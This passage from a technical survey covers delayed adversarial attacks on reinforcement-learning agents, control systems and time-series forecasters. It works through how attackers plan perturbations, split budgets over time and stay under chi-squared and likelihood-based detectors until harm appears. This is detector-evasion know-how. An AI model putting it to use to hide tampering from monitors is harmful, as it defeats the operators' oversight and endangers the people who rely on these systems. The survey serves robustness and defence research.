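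| Time to plan | Planned: missed | Planned: earlier lights changed | Greedy: missed | Greedy: earlier lights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.25 s | 1 | 14 | 0 | 25 |
| 2.5 s | 1 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| 5 s | 1 | 58 | 0 | 98 |

With no time to plan, the attack missed three lights and did not cause the collision, but with 1.25 seconds it missed only one and the collision happened. The greedy attacker hit every target when it could start early, so changing the lights required an early start but not planning. Planning made the preparation less conspicuous because the planned attack only turned green lights yellow, while the greedy attack turned them red. A yellow light would not make the driver brake, and many cars do not display it.

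The contrast was sharper in the scenario with the suppressed warning. Given 1.25 seconds, the planned attack hit all ten targets without changing any of the 25 earlier lights. The greedy attack changed 23 of them, and the sum of its squared changes was about thirty times that of the planned attack.

The attack needed large perturbations. To suppress all ten warnings, the attacker had to be able to change a measurement by up to 18 metres or metres per second, although the cars were closing at only 10 metres per second. With a limit of 16, the attack suppressed four warnings, and with a limit of 14 it suppressed none. A tighter limit also forced the attacker to start earlier, because the error took longer to build up in the filter.

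The collision was a delayed effect, but the wrong lights were not, because the attacker kept falsifying measurements throughout the target interval. The last false measurement came at step 107 and the driver began to brake at step 132, so the cars collided at least 1.25 seconds after the attack window closed. There was no dormancy period in between, since the missing red light was already a visible error.

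### The attacker's decision process

These attacks ran in an open loop while the attacker was acting. In a closed loop, each perturbation can change the situations in which the attacker acts later, so the attacker has a sequential decision problem whose actions are the perturbations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, build on an earlier proof that a fixed, memoryless policy and its environment can be merged into one Markov decision process for the attacker. If the environment is in state s and the attacker shows the policy the false state s + η, the probability of moving to s′ is

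P(s′ | s, η) = Σ π(a | s + η) · p(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the policy's possible actions a. The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. The best policy in this new process is the most damaging attack within the budget, so any method that trains agents can also train attackers. The attacker does not need the victim's gradients, only the chance to run it many times.

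The value function of this process accounts for late harm because it includes the victim's losses after its observations are correct again, as in the example of the can-collecting robot's battery gauge.

A small grid world shows that such attacks do not depend on flaws in neural networks. The agent had an exact, optimal policy for reaching a goal while avoiding traps. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell, and the best attack made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. On two simulated runners, a strong earlier attack made the agents stop, while the learned attacker made them run in the opposite direction, which earned them large negative rewards.

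*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generalises the construction to attackers who can also change the environment's state, the victim's actions or its rewards. The attacker's reward can be any function of the state, the action and the victim's reward, such as 1 whenever the victim takes the action that a target policy would choose and 0 otherwise. The new process is only polynomially larger than the original, so for small problems the attacker can compute the best attack exactly.

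Neither construction has an effect window, but one can be added to either. The attacker then receives a reward only in the effect window, receives a penalty for abnormal behaviour during the dormancy period, and can choose only η = 0 after the attack window closes. For this process to be Markov, its state must include the step number, any remaining budget and, if the victim is recurrent, its hidden state. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the attacker could have different futures.

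Most learned attackers minimise the victim's total reward, with a separate limit on each perturbation, and this objective does nothing to delay the harm. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the attacker's goal this way, and Wang and colleagues used a baseline with the same goal in their study of slowly varying perturbations. An attacker that discounts future rewards will wait only if waiting does much more damage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, harm 60 steps from now counts for 55% as much as harm now, and with a factor of 0.9 it counts for 0.2%.

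A reward that arrives long after the perturbation also makes learning harder, because the attacker has to work out which of many perturbations led to the reward. Gong and colleagues formulated their speech attack as a decision process with a single reward at the end, and used imitation learning to avoid this problem.

### Imposing a different goal

An attacker may want the victim to pursue a different goal, not just to fail. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, tried this with deep Q-networks that had learned to win at Pong. The new goal was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen with the ball, whether or not the opponent returned it. The ball takes time to cross the screen, so the reward comes later than the paddle movement that earned it.

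In one attack, the attacker places a second network in front of the victim to compute a perturbation for each input. The attacker then trains the two networks as one deep Q-network for a new reward, updating only the attacking network. This requires the victim's gradients and a copy of the game, but the attacker does not have to specify which action the victim should take.

The attack worked on eight victims, five that the researchers had trained and three from OpenAI. Without an attack, the victims accidentally hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained for that goal from the beginning. The perturbations had an l2 norm of at most 2.8 across the four stacked screens. They were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they would not disturb a human player.

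A simpler attack used one of those specially trained agents to pick the best action and the fast gradient sign method to make the victim take it. On the researchers' own victims, it forced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and performed about as well as the trained attack. On the OpenAI agents, it forced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time and performed worse than the trained attack. The trained attack may have done better because it learned from the victim's responses and could favour actions that the victim was easy to push towards.

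The perturbation continued on every frame, as in the enchanting attack, so the experiment shows control over a long-term outcome but not persistence. Later work allows more flexible goals. *RAT* (2024) uses human preferences to define the target behaviour, then trains an attacker to induce it under the same kind of limit on each observation.

### Spreading a budget over time

If the budget is a total for several steps, the attacker also has to decide when to use it. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, for an attacker who alters the agent's actions before they reach the motors rather than its observations. Their myopic attack has a fixed budget b at every step. Their look-ahead attack has a total budget B for the next H steps and can divide it unevenly. For a fair comparison, they set b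 = B/H.

The look-ahead attacker runs a copy of the agent and environment H steps ahead and computes a desired perturbation for each step. It scales these perturbations down to fit the total budget, giving more of the budget to steps with larger desired perturbations, and applies the first perturbation. At the next step, it plans again with the remaining budget and horizon. When the horizon runs out, the attacker resets both.

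The main test used an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, with ten episodes per condition. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack noticeably reduced the agent's reward. With B = 5, the myopic attack also had an effect, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. At higher budgets its advantage shrank, as both attacks approached the most damage they could do. Doubling H to 10 generally weakened the attacks, since the same budget had to cover twice as many steps.

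In one episode, the spacecraft landed, took off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel. By then the attacker had stopped disturbing the spacecraft's sideways movement, which no longer affected the reward, and used its whole budget on the vertical engine.

Despite its name, the "look-ahead" method is closer to the strategically timed attack than to a plan for delayed harm. According to the pseudocode, the simulated future follows the agent's normal actions, not the perturbed ones. The attacker therefore learns when the agent will be vulnerable but not how a perturbation now would change the situations that follow. In the three-step example, what happens at step 3 would give the attacker no reason to prefer q to p unless its estimate of the immediate reward already included later consequences. For some agents it does, because the attack uses the agent's action values where the agent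 has them. For the landing agent, the attack used the policy's action probabilities, assuming that likely actions are good ones.

### Perturbations that depend on earlier ones

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attackers who consider only the current state and future rewards produce perturbations that fit together poorly over time. Their attack computes each perturbation with a Transformer that reads the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. The Transformer attends in parallel to three stretches of history, by default the last 5, 10 and 20 steps.

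The attacker learns from recorded attacks, many of which may be poor. To pick out the good parts, it estimates the advantage A of each perturbation, meaning how much more it achieves for the attacker than is typical in that situation. It then replaces A with

A / (1 + λ|A|)

which leaves small values almost unchanged but never exceeds 1/λ in size. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and one of 10 becomes 0.91, so a single wild overestimate cannot dominate the training. During an attack, the network estimates the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match it.

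He and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games, a set of simulated bodies and a football game. In Breakout, agents trained with four different algorithms scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. With white-box access, the attack reduced these scores to between 6 and 8. When the attacker had to use a substitute agent, the scores were between 20 and 28, compared with 41 to 48 for the strongest rival method. He and colleagues report an overall improvement of about 3% over earlier attacks that also learn from future rewards.

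Against Pong agents with one of three defences, the new attack did the most damage in eight of twelve combinations of defence and agent. It was fast, taking 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation. Its effectiveness depended heavily on the quality of the recordings used to train it. In Qbert, the same kind of attacker reduced one agent's score from about 17,900 points to 237 after training on recordings of effective attacks, but only to about 5,000 after training on recordings of random ones.

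In the football results, simple gradient attacks mostly made the player lose the ball, which reduced the immediate reward to zero. The new attack, which takes a longer view, tended to make the player pass to an opponent. This led to goals for the other side and negative rewards.

It is less clear that the history explains the improvement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a result showing that the best attack on a memoryless policy depends only on the current state, if the attacker can see that state in full. Earlier perturbations matter only if they are still in the victim's frame stack or hidden state, or if they help the attacker infer something it can't observe. Replacing the three stretches of history with ordinary attention did weaken the attack, but it changed how the network processes the history and did not remove it, so the gain could come from easier training. The objective also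 covers the victim's total reward, with perturbations at every step and no effect window, so a perturbation that fits well with earlier ones need not have any effect after the attacker stops.

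## Constraints that keep the early stage inconspicuous

A defender might monitor the model's inputs, its behaviour or the score of an automatic detector. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed until the effect window has to limit how much the attack changes whichever of these the defender monitors.

### What the attacker can limit

| Limited quantity | Typical form |
|---|---|
| Size of each change | ‖η(t)‖ ≤ ε at every step |
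| Total change over the episode | ‖η(0)‖ + … + ‖η(T)‖ ≤ B |
| Number and adjacency of altered steps | η(t) ≠ 0 at no more than N steps, perhaps in one unbroken run |
| Departure from normal output | ‖y(t) − y₀(t)‖ ≤ κ during the dormancy period |
| Detector score | g(t) stays below the alarm threshold |

Here y₀ is the output of the unattacked run and g is the detector's score. An attack can meet one limit and violate another. For example, changing one pixel barely alters the input, but the attack is obvious if it makes a car swerve immediately.

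*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) limited the attacker to altering a small share of the pixels, in the extreme case a single one, in a few selected frames. Lee and colleagues' total budget renews every five or ten steps, so it does not limit the whole episode.

An attack can succeed by altering very few steps. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a trained attacker needed three steps per life to defeat agents in Pong and Breakout, compared with six and five for the strategically timed attack. Against simulated bodies, it needed one step for a hopper, two for a pendulum, three for a walker and five for a cheetah. With a single altered step, most of the hopper's lost reward must have come after the input was clean again, probably because the hopper lost its balance and fell. An effect that persists through the body in this way does not require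 a quiet period.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* both give avoiding detection as a reason to attack few steps. The reasoning is sound if a detector tests each input separately. If it catches an altered frame 5% of the time, the chance that every altered frame goes undetected is 86% for three frames and 0.6% for a hundred. This advantage disappears if attacking fewer steps requires much larger changes to each frame.

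### One unbroken run of steps

A cap on the number of attacked steps still lets the attacker choose when they occur. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks on scattered critical moments can take too long to compute and require an attacker who can tamper with the input at any time, which is often unrealistic. Their attack, SequΛ, uses some of the same ideas about critical moments but is limited to altering a small number of consecutive steps.

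They tested it on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with continuous states and actions. Attacks confined to brief windows sharply reduced the agents' performance and were as effective as attacks on scattered steps.

This limit suits a delayed attack because it gives the attack window a definite end. It also lets changes build up. In the one-number memory with a = 0.9, five consecutive additions of 0.1 leave a difference of 0.41, while the same additions spaced ten steps apart leave 0.15. However, Krish and Rahmati measured only lost performance, so a robot that fell over during the attack window would count as a successful attack.

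### Hard limits and penalties

An attacker can impose a limit in two ways. A hard limit excludes every perturbation that exceeds it:

minimise L(late) subject to D(early) ≤ κ

where L(late) is the attacker's loss in the effect window and D(early) is the early departure from normal. A penalty makes early departures costly without excluding them:

minimise L(late) + λ·D(early)

The time-window objective of Joe and colleagues is of the second kind.

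Suppose a perturbation of size s does late harm worth G·s to the attacker and causes an early departure of s². If the departure has a hard limit of 0.25, the attacker chooses s = 0.5 whatever G is. If the attacker instead subtracts a penalty of λ times the departure, with λ = 1, the best choice is s = G/2, so raising G from 1 to 4 raises the early departure from 0.25 to 4. An attacker who uses a penalty will therefore accept a large risk of early detection when the late harm is valuable enough.

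In well-behaved convex problems, every hard limit has a corresponding penalty weight that gives the same solution. But that weight changes with the situation, and for neural networks no such weight may exist.

### When a change stays silent

The strictest hard limit is κ = 0, which means that the output does not change at all during the dormancy period. In a linear model, there is an exact condition for this:

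h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

If the attacker adds d to the input at step t, the hidden state differs by Bd at step t+1, by ABd at step t+2, and so on. The output differs by CAᵏBd at step t+k+1. The output therefore first changes k+1 steps after the input does, where k is the smallest number for which CAᵏBd is not zero.

A shift register with three cells shows this. The input enters cell 3, the contents of every cell move down one place at each step, and the output is the content of cell 1. If all inputs are 0 and the attacker adds 0.5 at step t, the cells contain:

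| Step | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t+1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| t+2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| t+3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| t+4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CB and CAB are both zero and CA²B is 1, so k = 2 and the effect appears at step t+3. The perturbation can be any size without changing the output before then. Someone who could inspect the cells would notice it at step t+1.

If a perturbation to a linear model whose state has n numbers has not changed the output after n steps, it never will. A register of n cells has the longest delay possible for such a model. A linear model of the hypothetical steering controller, which receives an altered image at step 0 and first goes wrong at step 61, would need at least 61 numbers in its state.

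A model with more outputs usually gives the attacker fewer steps in which to keep the attack hidden, because each output at each step adds a condition that the change in the state must satisfy. For example, if the state has 512 numbers and the model computes six action scores, keeping the scores unchanged for 60 steps imposes 360 conditions. That leaves at least 152 independent directions in which the state could change unnoticed. After 86 steps there would usually be none left. The attacker must also find an input change that moves the state in one of those directions, and the direction must affect later decisions.

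### What a second input can cancel

In the register, a second change to the same input cannot hide the first, because it reaches the output one step too late. An attacker who controls two inputs can do more. Suppose the output is the sum of two components of the state, one of which forgets quickly:

u(t+1) = 0.5u(t) + p(t)

v(t+1) = 0.99v(t) + q(t)

y(t) = u(t) + v(t)

Adding 0.1 to q alone would change the next output by 0.1. If the attacker also subtracts 0.1 from p, the two changes cancel and the output is normal. But u loses its share faster than v, so the output is off by 0.049 one step later and by 0.092 five steps later.

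To keep the output normal, the attacker must keep subtracting about 0.049 from p at every step. The error appears in the output as soon as the attacker stops. Control theorists use the term "zero dynamics" for state movements that leave the output at zero in this way. These movements can hide an attack while it is happening, but here they provide no dormancy period afterwards.

### Approximate silence in nonlinear models

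In a nonlinear model, A, B and C are Jacobians, which describe only small changes and depend on inputs the attacker may not have seen yet. Satisfying the silence condition removes the part of the early effect that is proportional to the perturbation, but usually leaves a part proportional to its square. If a perturbation causes an early error of 0.01 and a late one of 0.1, halving it reduces the early error to about 0.0025 and the late one to about 0.05. The attacker can therefore make the early error as small as necessary by shrinking the perturbation, but this also reduces the later harm.

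In special cases, a perturbation can still have no effect at all before the effect window, for instance if it changes only units that are switched off until then. A policy that always takes its top-ranked action can also hide small errors.

### Innovations and the chi-squared detector

Many control systems predict each sensor reading before it arrives. The innovation is the gap between the measured reading and the predicted one:

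ν(t) = measured reading − predicted reading

A Kalman filter predicts each measurement from its previous state estimate and the latest control signal. Without an attack, and if the filter's model is accurate, the innovations (the differences between actual and predicted measurements) average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

The chi-squared detector raises an alarm when the innovation is too large for its normal variation. For one sensor with standard deviation σ, its score is

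g(t) = ν(t)²/σ²

If the filter predicts a distance of 20.0 metres, the sensor measures 20.6 metres and σ is 0.3 metres, the score is 4. An alarm threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm at 1% of steps. With several sensors, the score combines their innovations and accounts for correlations between them.

### Reaching a target without setting off the alarm

Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Cyber Physical Attacks with Control Objectives*, designed attacks that drive a system to a chosen state by a deadline while keeping this score low. The attacker can falsify some of the sensor readings and control signals, and knows the system's equations and its controller. The objective is a penalty version, which adds up over all steps

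α · (squared distance from the target) + (detection score)

with suitable weights on the components. The size of the attack has no cost of its own, so a large change that leaves the innovations alone is free. A higher α brings the system closer to the target and raises the detector's score, but no choice of α guarantees a particular probability of detection.

For that guarantee, Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. An attack adds a bias to the innovation, and the square of this bias, in units of the innovation's normal variance, may not exceed δ at any step. With δ = 0, the alarm sounds exactly as often as it would without an attack. With a positive δ below the alarm threshold c, the probability of an alarm at each step is at most

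P(g₀ > (√c − √δ)²)

where g₀ is the score without an attack. For one sensor with a threshold of 6.63 and δ = 1, this bound is 12%, and the true probability is 6%.

That guarantee applies to a detector that judges each step separately. Over 76 steps, a 6% probability of an alarm at each step produces about four alarms, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, so an operator who counted alarms would have good reason to be suspicious. The optimal attack also uses the full bias allowed.

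If the bias has a hard limit at every step, an attacker acting in real time may make a change that is acceptable now but makes it impossible to stay within the limit later. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only changes that leave at least one acceptable continuation. An attacker who makes no changes from the start always meets this requirement.

They tested the method on a linear model of a helicopter with ten state variables, a sensor for each, and four actuators. The attacker wanted to give the helicopter a particular vertical and lateral velocity and could act from step 0 to step 75.

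| Attacker can alter | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 actuators and 8 sensors | 0 | Reaches the target |
| 2 actuators and 4 sensors | 0 | Can only abstain |
| 2 actuators and 4 sensors | 1 | Reaches the target |

For the weaker attacker, strict invisibility ruled out any attack at all, while a modest allowance was enough for success.

Planning also helped more when limits were tight. A greedy attack, which minimised only the next step's distance from the target, fell further behind the optimal attack as δ decreased. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit leaves few acceptable changes at each step and that greedy choices reduce the number available later.

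These attacks are not delayed. The attacker may alter signals until the deadline, and the objective in the helicopter test penalised distance from the target equally at every step, so the attacker had no reason to wait.

### The price of strict stealth

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, defined stealth against every possible detector that examines the readings, including the chi-squared detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than during normal operation. This requires the readings to have exactly the same probability distribution with and without the attack.

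They also defined a graded version. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its probability of missing the attack below some fixed level can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) in the long run, where k is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01, this expression is 0.55 after 60 steps and 0.007 after 500. The expression describes only a long-run rate, but it suggests that an attack could be hard to detect over a short dormancy period and easy to detect over a long one.

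Bai and colleagues measured damage by the squared error of the filter's predictions. For a system with one sensor, the largest possible increase z, in units of the innovation's normal variance, satisfies

z − ln(1 + z) = 2ε

| ε | Largest increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

A strictly stealthy attacker can therefore do no damage. But an attacker who accepts a very small risk of detection can do damage that is large relative to that risk. For small ε, z is about 2√ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the damage only by a factor of 10.

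The apparent conflict with the helicopter result comes from a difference in what the attackers control. Bai and colleagues assume a system without zero dynamics and an attacker who can replace only the control signal, so any systematic effect on the state shows up in the readings. The helicopter's attacker could reach the target with δ = 0 because it could also falsify the readings and remove the evidence.

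In some systems, an attack can reach the upper limit on damage. It makes the innovations larger but keeps them random and unrelated over time, because a detector could notice a steady bias. The attacker needs to know the system's equations and the normal control signal to compute this attack, but gains nothing from also observing the state.

### A design based on likelihood

Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, return to the penalty approach with a different measure of detectability. They ask how much more likely the whole record of innovations is under the attack than without it. The average logarithm of this ratio is the detectability S, and the attacker minimises

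S − λ·(damage) + (cost of tampering with the state)

Here λ weights damage, so a larger λ means a bolder attacker. Without the last term, nothing would directly restrain changes to the state, so the problem would have no best solution.

The likelihood's advantage over a chi-squared detector is clearest when readings arrive very often. A slow drift adds almost nothing to any single innovation compared with the noise, so a detector that uses only the innovations' sizes misses it. The likelihood also depends on their direction, so many small deviations in the same direction add up.

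Zhou and Hu give an exact condition under which an attack planned in advance is invisible to any detector that uses only the innovations. At every moment, the false component of the reading must cancel the change that the attack on the state has caused. If the attacker pushes a vehicle sideways at 10 centimetres a second, the position reading must be wrong by 10 centimetres after one second and 50 after five. As in the example with u and v, the gap becomes visible if the attacker stops falsifying the reading.

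Evasion attacks alter only what the model receives, so in these linear systems they always leave some trace in the innovations, although it may be too faint to detect in the noise. An attack that changes only the state can sometimes leave no trace.

In simulations of a system that tends to return to zero, the optimal attacks visibly shifted the true state while the agent's estimate hardly changed. They did more damage than random noise or a sine wave and were harder to detect. Neither of those was designed for stealth, so a comparison with an attack under a hard limit would be more informative. An attack that adapted to the readings did more damage than one fixed in advance. Both could continue until the end of the simulation, so again neither attack's effects had to last through a period without interference.

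### What remains for the effect window

Limiting how much the output can change early on also limits the later harm. In the one-number memory, with the state as the output, suppose an attacker who alters the input at step 0 must keep the output within κ of normal until step 60. With a = 0.9, the deviation is largest at the start. By step 61 it is at most 0.002κ, and halving κ halves this bound.

Amplification makes a tight limit on the input easier to meet, but does little to get around a tight limit on the output. With a = 1.05, the departure is largest at the end of the dormancy period, where it still may not exceed κ. By step 70 it can have grown to at most 1.63κ, so if the limit is 5 centimetres of drift, the car ends up at most about 8 centimetres off course. Growth does allow a smaller initial perturbation, since a difference of 0.056κ at step 1 is enough to reach κ by step 60.

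To cause a large failure straight after a quiet period, the attacker needs either a change that the output does not reveal until the failure, as in the shift register, or a fork, where a small deviation leads to a very different outcome. A steering controller could put a vehicle 5 centimetres off course and still look normal, but that offset could decide which side of an obstacle the vehicle passes.

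## Delayed effects in time-series forecasting

Most forecasting models operate in an open loop, meaning that their predictions do not affect the quantity they predict. Overestimating electricity demand, for example, does not by itself make anyone use more. An altered reading can therefore affect later forecasts only through the model's input window or hidden state.

### Two meanings of delay

Every forecast has a time when the model makes it and a time it describes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) writes ŷⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the prediction made at time k for time j. An attack can be "delayed" relative to either time.

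In a late-horizon error, the model's current forecast is wrong about a distant time. For example, a demand forecast issued at midnight might be accurate up to 5 pm and far too low for 6 pm. In a carry-over error, a later forecast is wrong because an old altered reading is still in the model's input window. For example, an attacker might falsify only the 9 am meter reading and still spoil the forecast made at noon.

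An error late in the forecast horizon is not a delayed effect, because the model computes the figure for 6 pm while the attack window is still open, and the figure is wrong as soon as it appears. The consequences can still come late, as they do for the agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze, because nobody can check the figure against actual demand until 6 pm. But a newer forecast will often replace it by then, so the error does harm only if someone has already acted on it, for instance by buying too little power in advance.

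A carry-over error is closer to a delayed effect, because the attacker has stopped tampering. But if the model has a fixed input window, the attack window lasts until the altered reading leaves the input, as with an altered screen in a frame stack. After that, the effect is exactly zero. The effect can last longer if the model carries a hidden state from one forecast to the next, like the recurrent models that Joe and colleagues attacked in real time. A recurrent network that resets its hidden state for each window has the same cut-off as any other fixed-window model. The effect can also last longer if forecasts influence later readings, as when an electricity price follows predicted demand.

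This distinction may not matter to an attacker who only wants to be gone before the harm occurs, since an input window can cover a week.

### Targeting one step of the horizon

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, let the attacker choose a set H of future steps and minimise

‖E[Y(H)] − t‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ η

Here δ is the change to the past readings, η is its budget, and t contains the values the attacker wants at the steps in H. The model produces a probability distribution for each future value, so E[Y(H)] is its average prediction for those steps.

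If H contains only step 24, nothing in this objective concerns the other 23 steps, and the attack is free to spoil them too. An attacker who wanted them to stay accurate could add a penalty

μ‖E[Y(rest)] − original forecast(rest)‖²

which would do the same job as the weight on steps outside the interval in the time-window objective of Joe and colleagues.

The experiments used DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, and targeted its forecast for either the first or the last step of the horizon. The budget η limits the square root of the sum of squared relative changes to the readings. For a window of 96 readings, η = 0.4 allows a change of about 4% to every reading or 40% to a single one. The table gives the errors at that budget as percentages of the true values.

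| Data (steps in the horizon) | First step: no attack | First step: attacked | Last step: no attack | Last step: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (30) | 0.8 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| M4 daily series (14) | 1.8 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
| Road traffic (24) | 14.6 | 34.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Electricity (24) | 7.1 | 32.0 | 9.3 | 19.6 |

The attack added only 40% to 75% as much error at the far end of the forecast horizon as at the first step. Yoon and colleagues report the error only at the attacked step, so it is unclear from their figures whether an attack on step 24 also changed the forecasts for steps 1 to 23.

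### Predictions fed back as inputs

DeepAR is autoregressive, which means that it predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next:

Y(h) = f(x; Y(1), …, Y(h−1))

An error passed on this way shrinks or grows as a difference in the one-number memory does. If a much simpler model predicts each value as 0.9 times the previous one plus 10, raising the last reading by 10 makes the tenth prediction 3.5 too high. With a multiplier of 1.05 instead of 0.9, the tenth prediction would be 16.3 too high, and the last prediction in the forecast would have the largest error.

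Real models also have a problem called exposure bias. In training they usually receive the true previous values, but in use they receive their own predictions and may never have learned to correct the errors in them.

Feeding predictions back into the model makes it harder to corrupt a late step alone. In the simple model, each prediction depends only on the one before, so a forecast that is unchanged at step 9 must also be unchanged at step 10. DeepAR's hidden state also carries information from the original readings, which gives an attacker a way to change step 10 directly, provided the earlier predictions hardly change. Other models compute all future steps at once from the input window, so they do not pass errors from one prediction to the next.

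This loop is closed only within a single forecast. The next forecast starts from real readings, so the model's errors do not build up across forecasts.

### Steering the whole forecast

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, pushed forecasts towards a complete target sequence. They adapted an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for image classifiers, which adjusts the input by minimising a loss directly instead of following only the sign of the gradient. The loss is

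L = α·L(frequency) + (1 − α)·L(time)

The time part adds the size of the perturbation to the squared distance between the forecast and the target. The frequency part compares the strengths of slow and fast cycles in the altered input with those in the original, and those in the forecast with those in the target. Feng and colleagues included the frequency part because forecasters tend to learn slow patterns and neglect fast ones.

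The target was 10% above the true future values at all 96 steps. The table shows the mean absolute distance from this target for PatchTST, a Transformer-based forecaster, on three of the six datasets. The data are normalised, and the attacker could change each input by up to 0.25.

| Data | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Fre-CW without frequency loss | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformers) | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
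| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity use | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

These figures are weaker evidence of control than they appear to be. On ETTh1 the unattacked forecast was 0.405 from the truth and 0.420 from the target, so most of the distance to the target was the model's ordinary forecasting error. An attack could shorten that distance by making the forecast more accurate. The attacker would also have to know the future to set such a target.

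The target covers the whole forecast horizon, so the experiment does not confine the error to later steps. The method could do so if the target matched the model's own forecast at the early steps and differed only at the later ones.

### One reading in several forecasts

When a model forecasts from a sliding window of recent readings, one corrupted reading affects every forecast whose window includes it. Suppose a model forecasts the next reading as a weighted average of the last four, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from newest to oldest. An attacker adds 10 to the reading at time 4. This raises the forecast made at time 4 by 4, and the next three by 3, 2 and 1. The forecast made at time 8 uses readings 5 to 8, so it is unaffected.

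When a forecaster takes the last L readings as input, one altered reading appears in up to L successive inputs. Most attacks on forecasters optimise each window separately, as if it were a new image, so they may assign the same reading different values in different windows. That is impossible if the attacker falsifies the data once and the model then reads the stored record.

Suppose that, without an attack, the forecast made at time 4 is 2 too high and the next three are each 1 too low. The attacker can change reading 4 by 10 in either direction and wants the largest total squared error. Raising the reading produces a larger error in the forecast made at time 4, but lowering it produces larger errors in the other three.

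| Forecast made at | Error, no attack | Error, reading raised | Error, reading lowered | Error, best choice in each window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 4 | +2 | +6 | −2 | +6 |
| Time 5 | −1 | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| Time 6 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Time 7 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of squares | 7 | 41 | 33 | 65 |

A realisable attack reaches 41. The figure of 65 requires reading 4 to be both 10 too high and 10 too low.

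### Attacks with one value per timestamp

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, built this constraint into an attack. For each timestamp, their method adds up the loss gradients from all the windows that contain it, and moves the reading in the direction of the sum. In the example, the sum is proportional to

2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.2

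which is positive, so the attacker correctly raises the reading. The full method takes ten such steps and uses momentum, meaning that each step also depends on the directions of the previous ones.

Su and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and four forecasting models with different architectures. Each model read 96 values and predicted the next 96, and the attacker could change every reading by up to 10%. For comparison, they adapted eight existing attacks by choosing at random among the conflicting values for each timestamp. The table gives the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the four models, when the attacker had full access to them.

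| Data | Summed gradients | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Electricity use | 25.7% | 8.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The constraint weakens the attacks considerably. On the traffic data, the new method raised the error of one model, TimesNet, by 15%. The fast gradient sign method raised it by 86% when each window could have its own values, but by only 3.8% after the random choice. The strongest unconstrained attack raised it by 105%. Experiments that optimise each window separately may therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do by falsifying a stored series.

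The new attack would still be hard to carry out in real time. The gradient for a timestamp depends on later readings and on the true values being forecast, so the attacker needs the whole series in advance. The attack also alters every reading, so no forecast has a clean input.

Yoon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of one false reading. They let DeepAR make a forecast, gave it one more reading, and measured how much its predictions for the remaining steps changed. A true reading changed them by 0.3% on the exchange-rate data, 0.7% on the M4 series and 1.7% on the electricity data. Doubling the reading changed them by 15.0%, 26.9% and 8.8%, respectively.

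This comparison has a proper baseline, because the same model also received the true reading. But it covers only the first forecast after the change, when the false reading was the most recent. Repeating the measurement as clean readings arrived would show how quickly the effect faded.

### Choosing when to attack a live stream

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked forecasts of household electricity use as the data arrived. The model was a convolutional network that predicted the next minute's use from a short run of recent measurements. The attacker had full access to the model but only a limited buffer of recent data, and altered fewer than 10% of the time steps.

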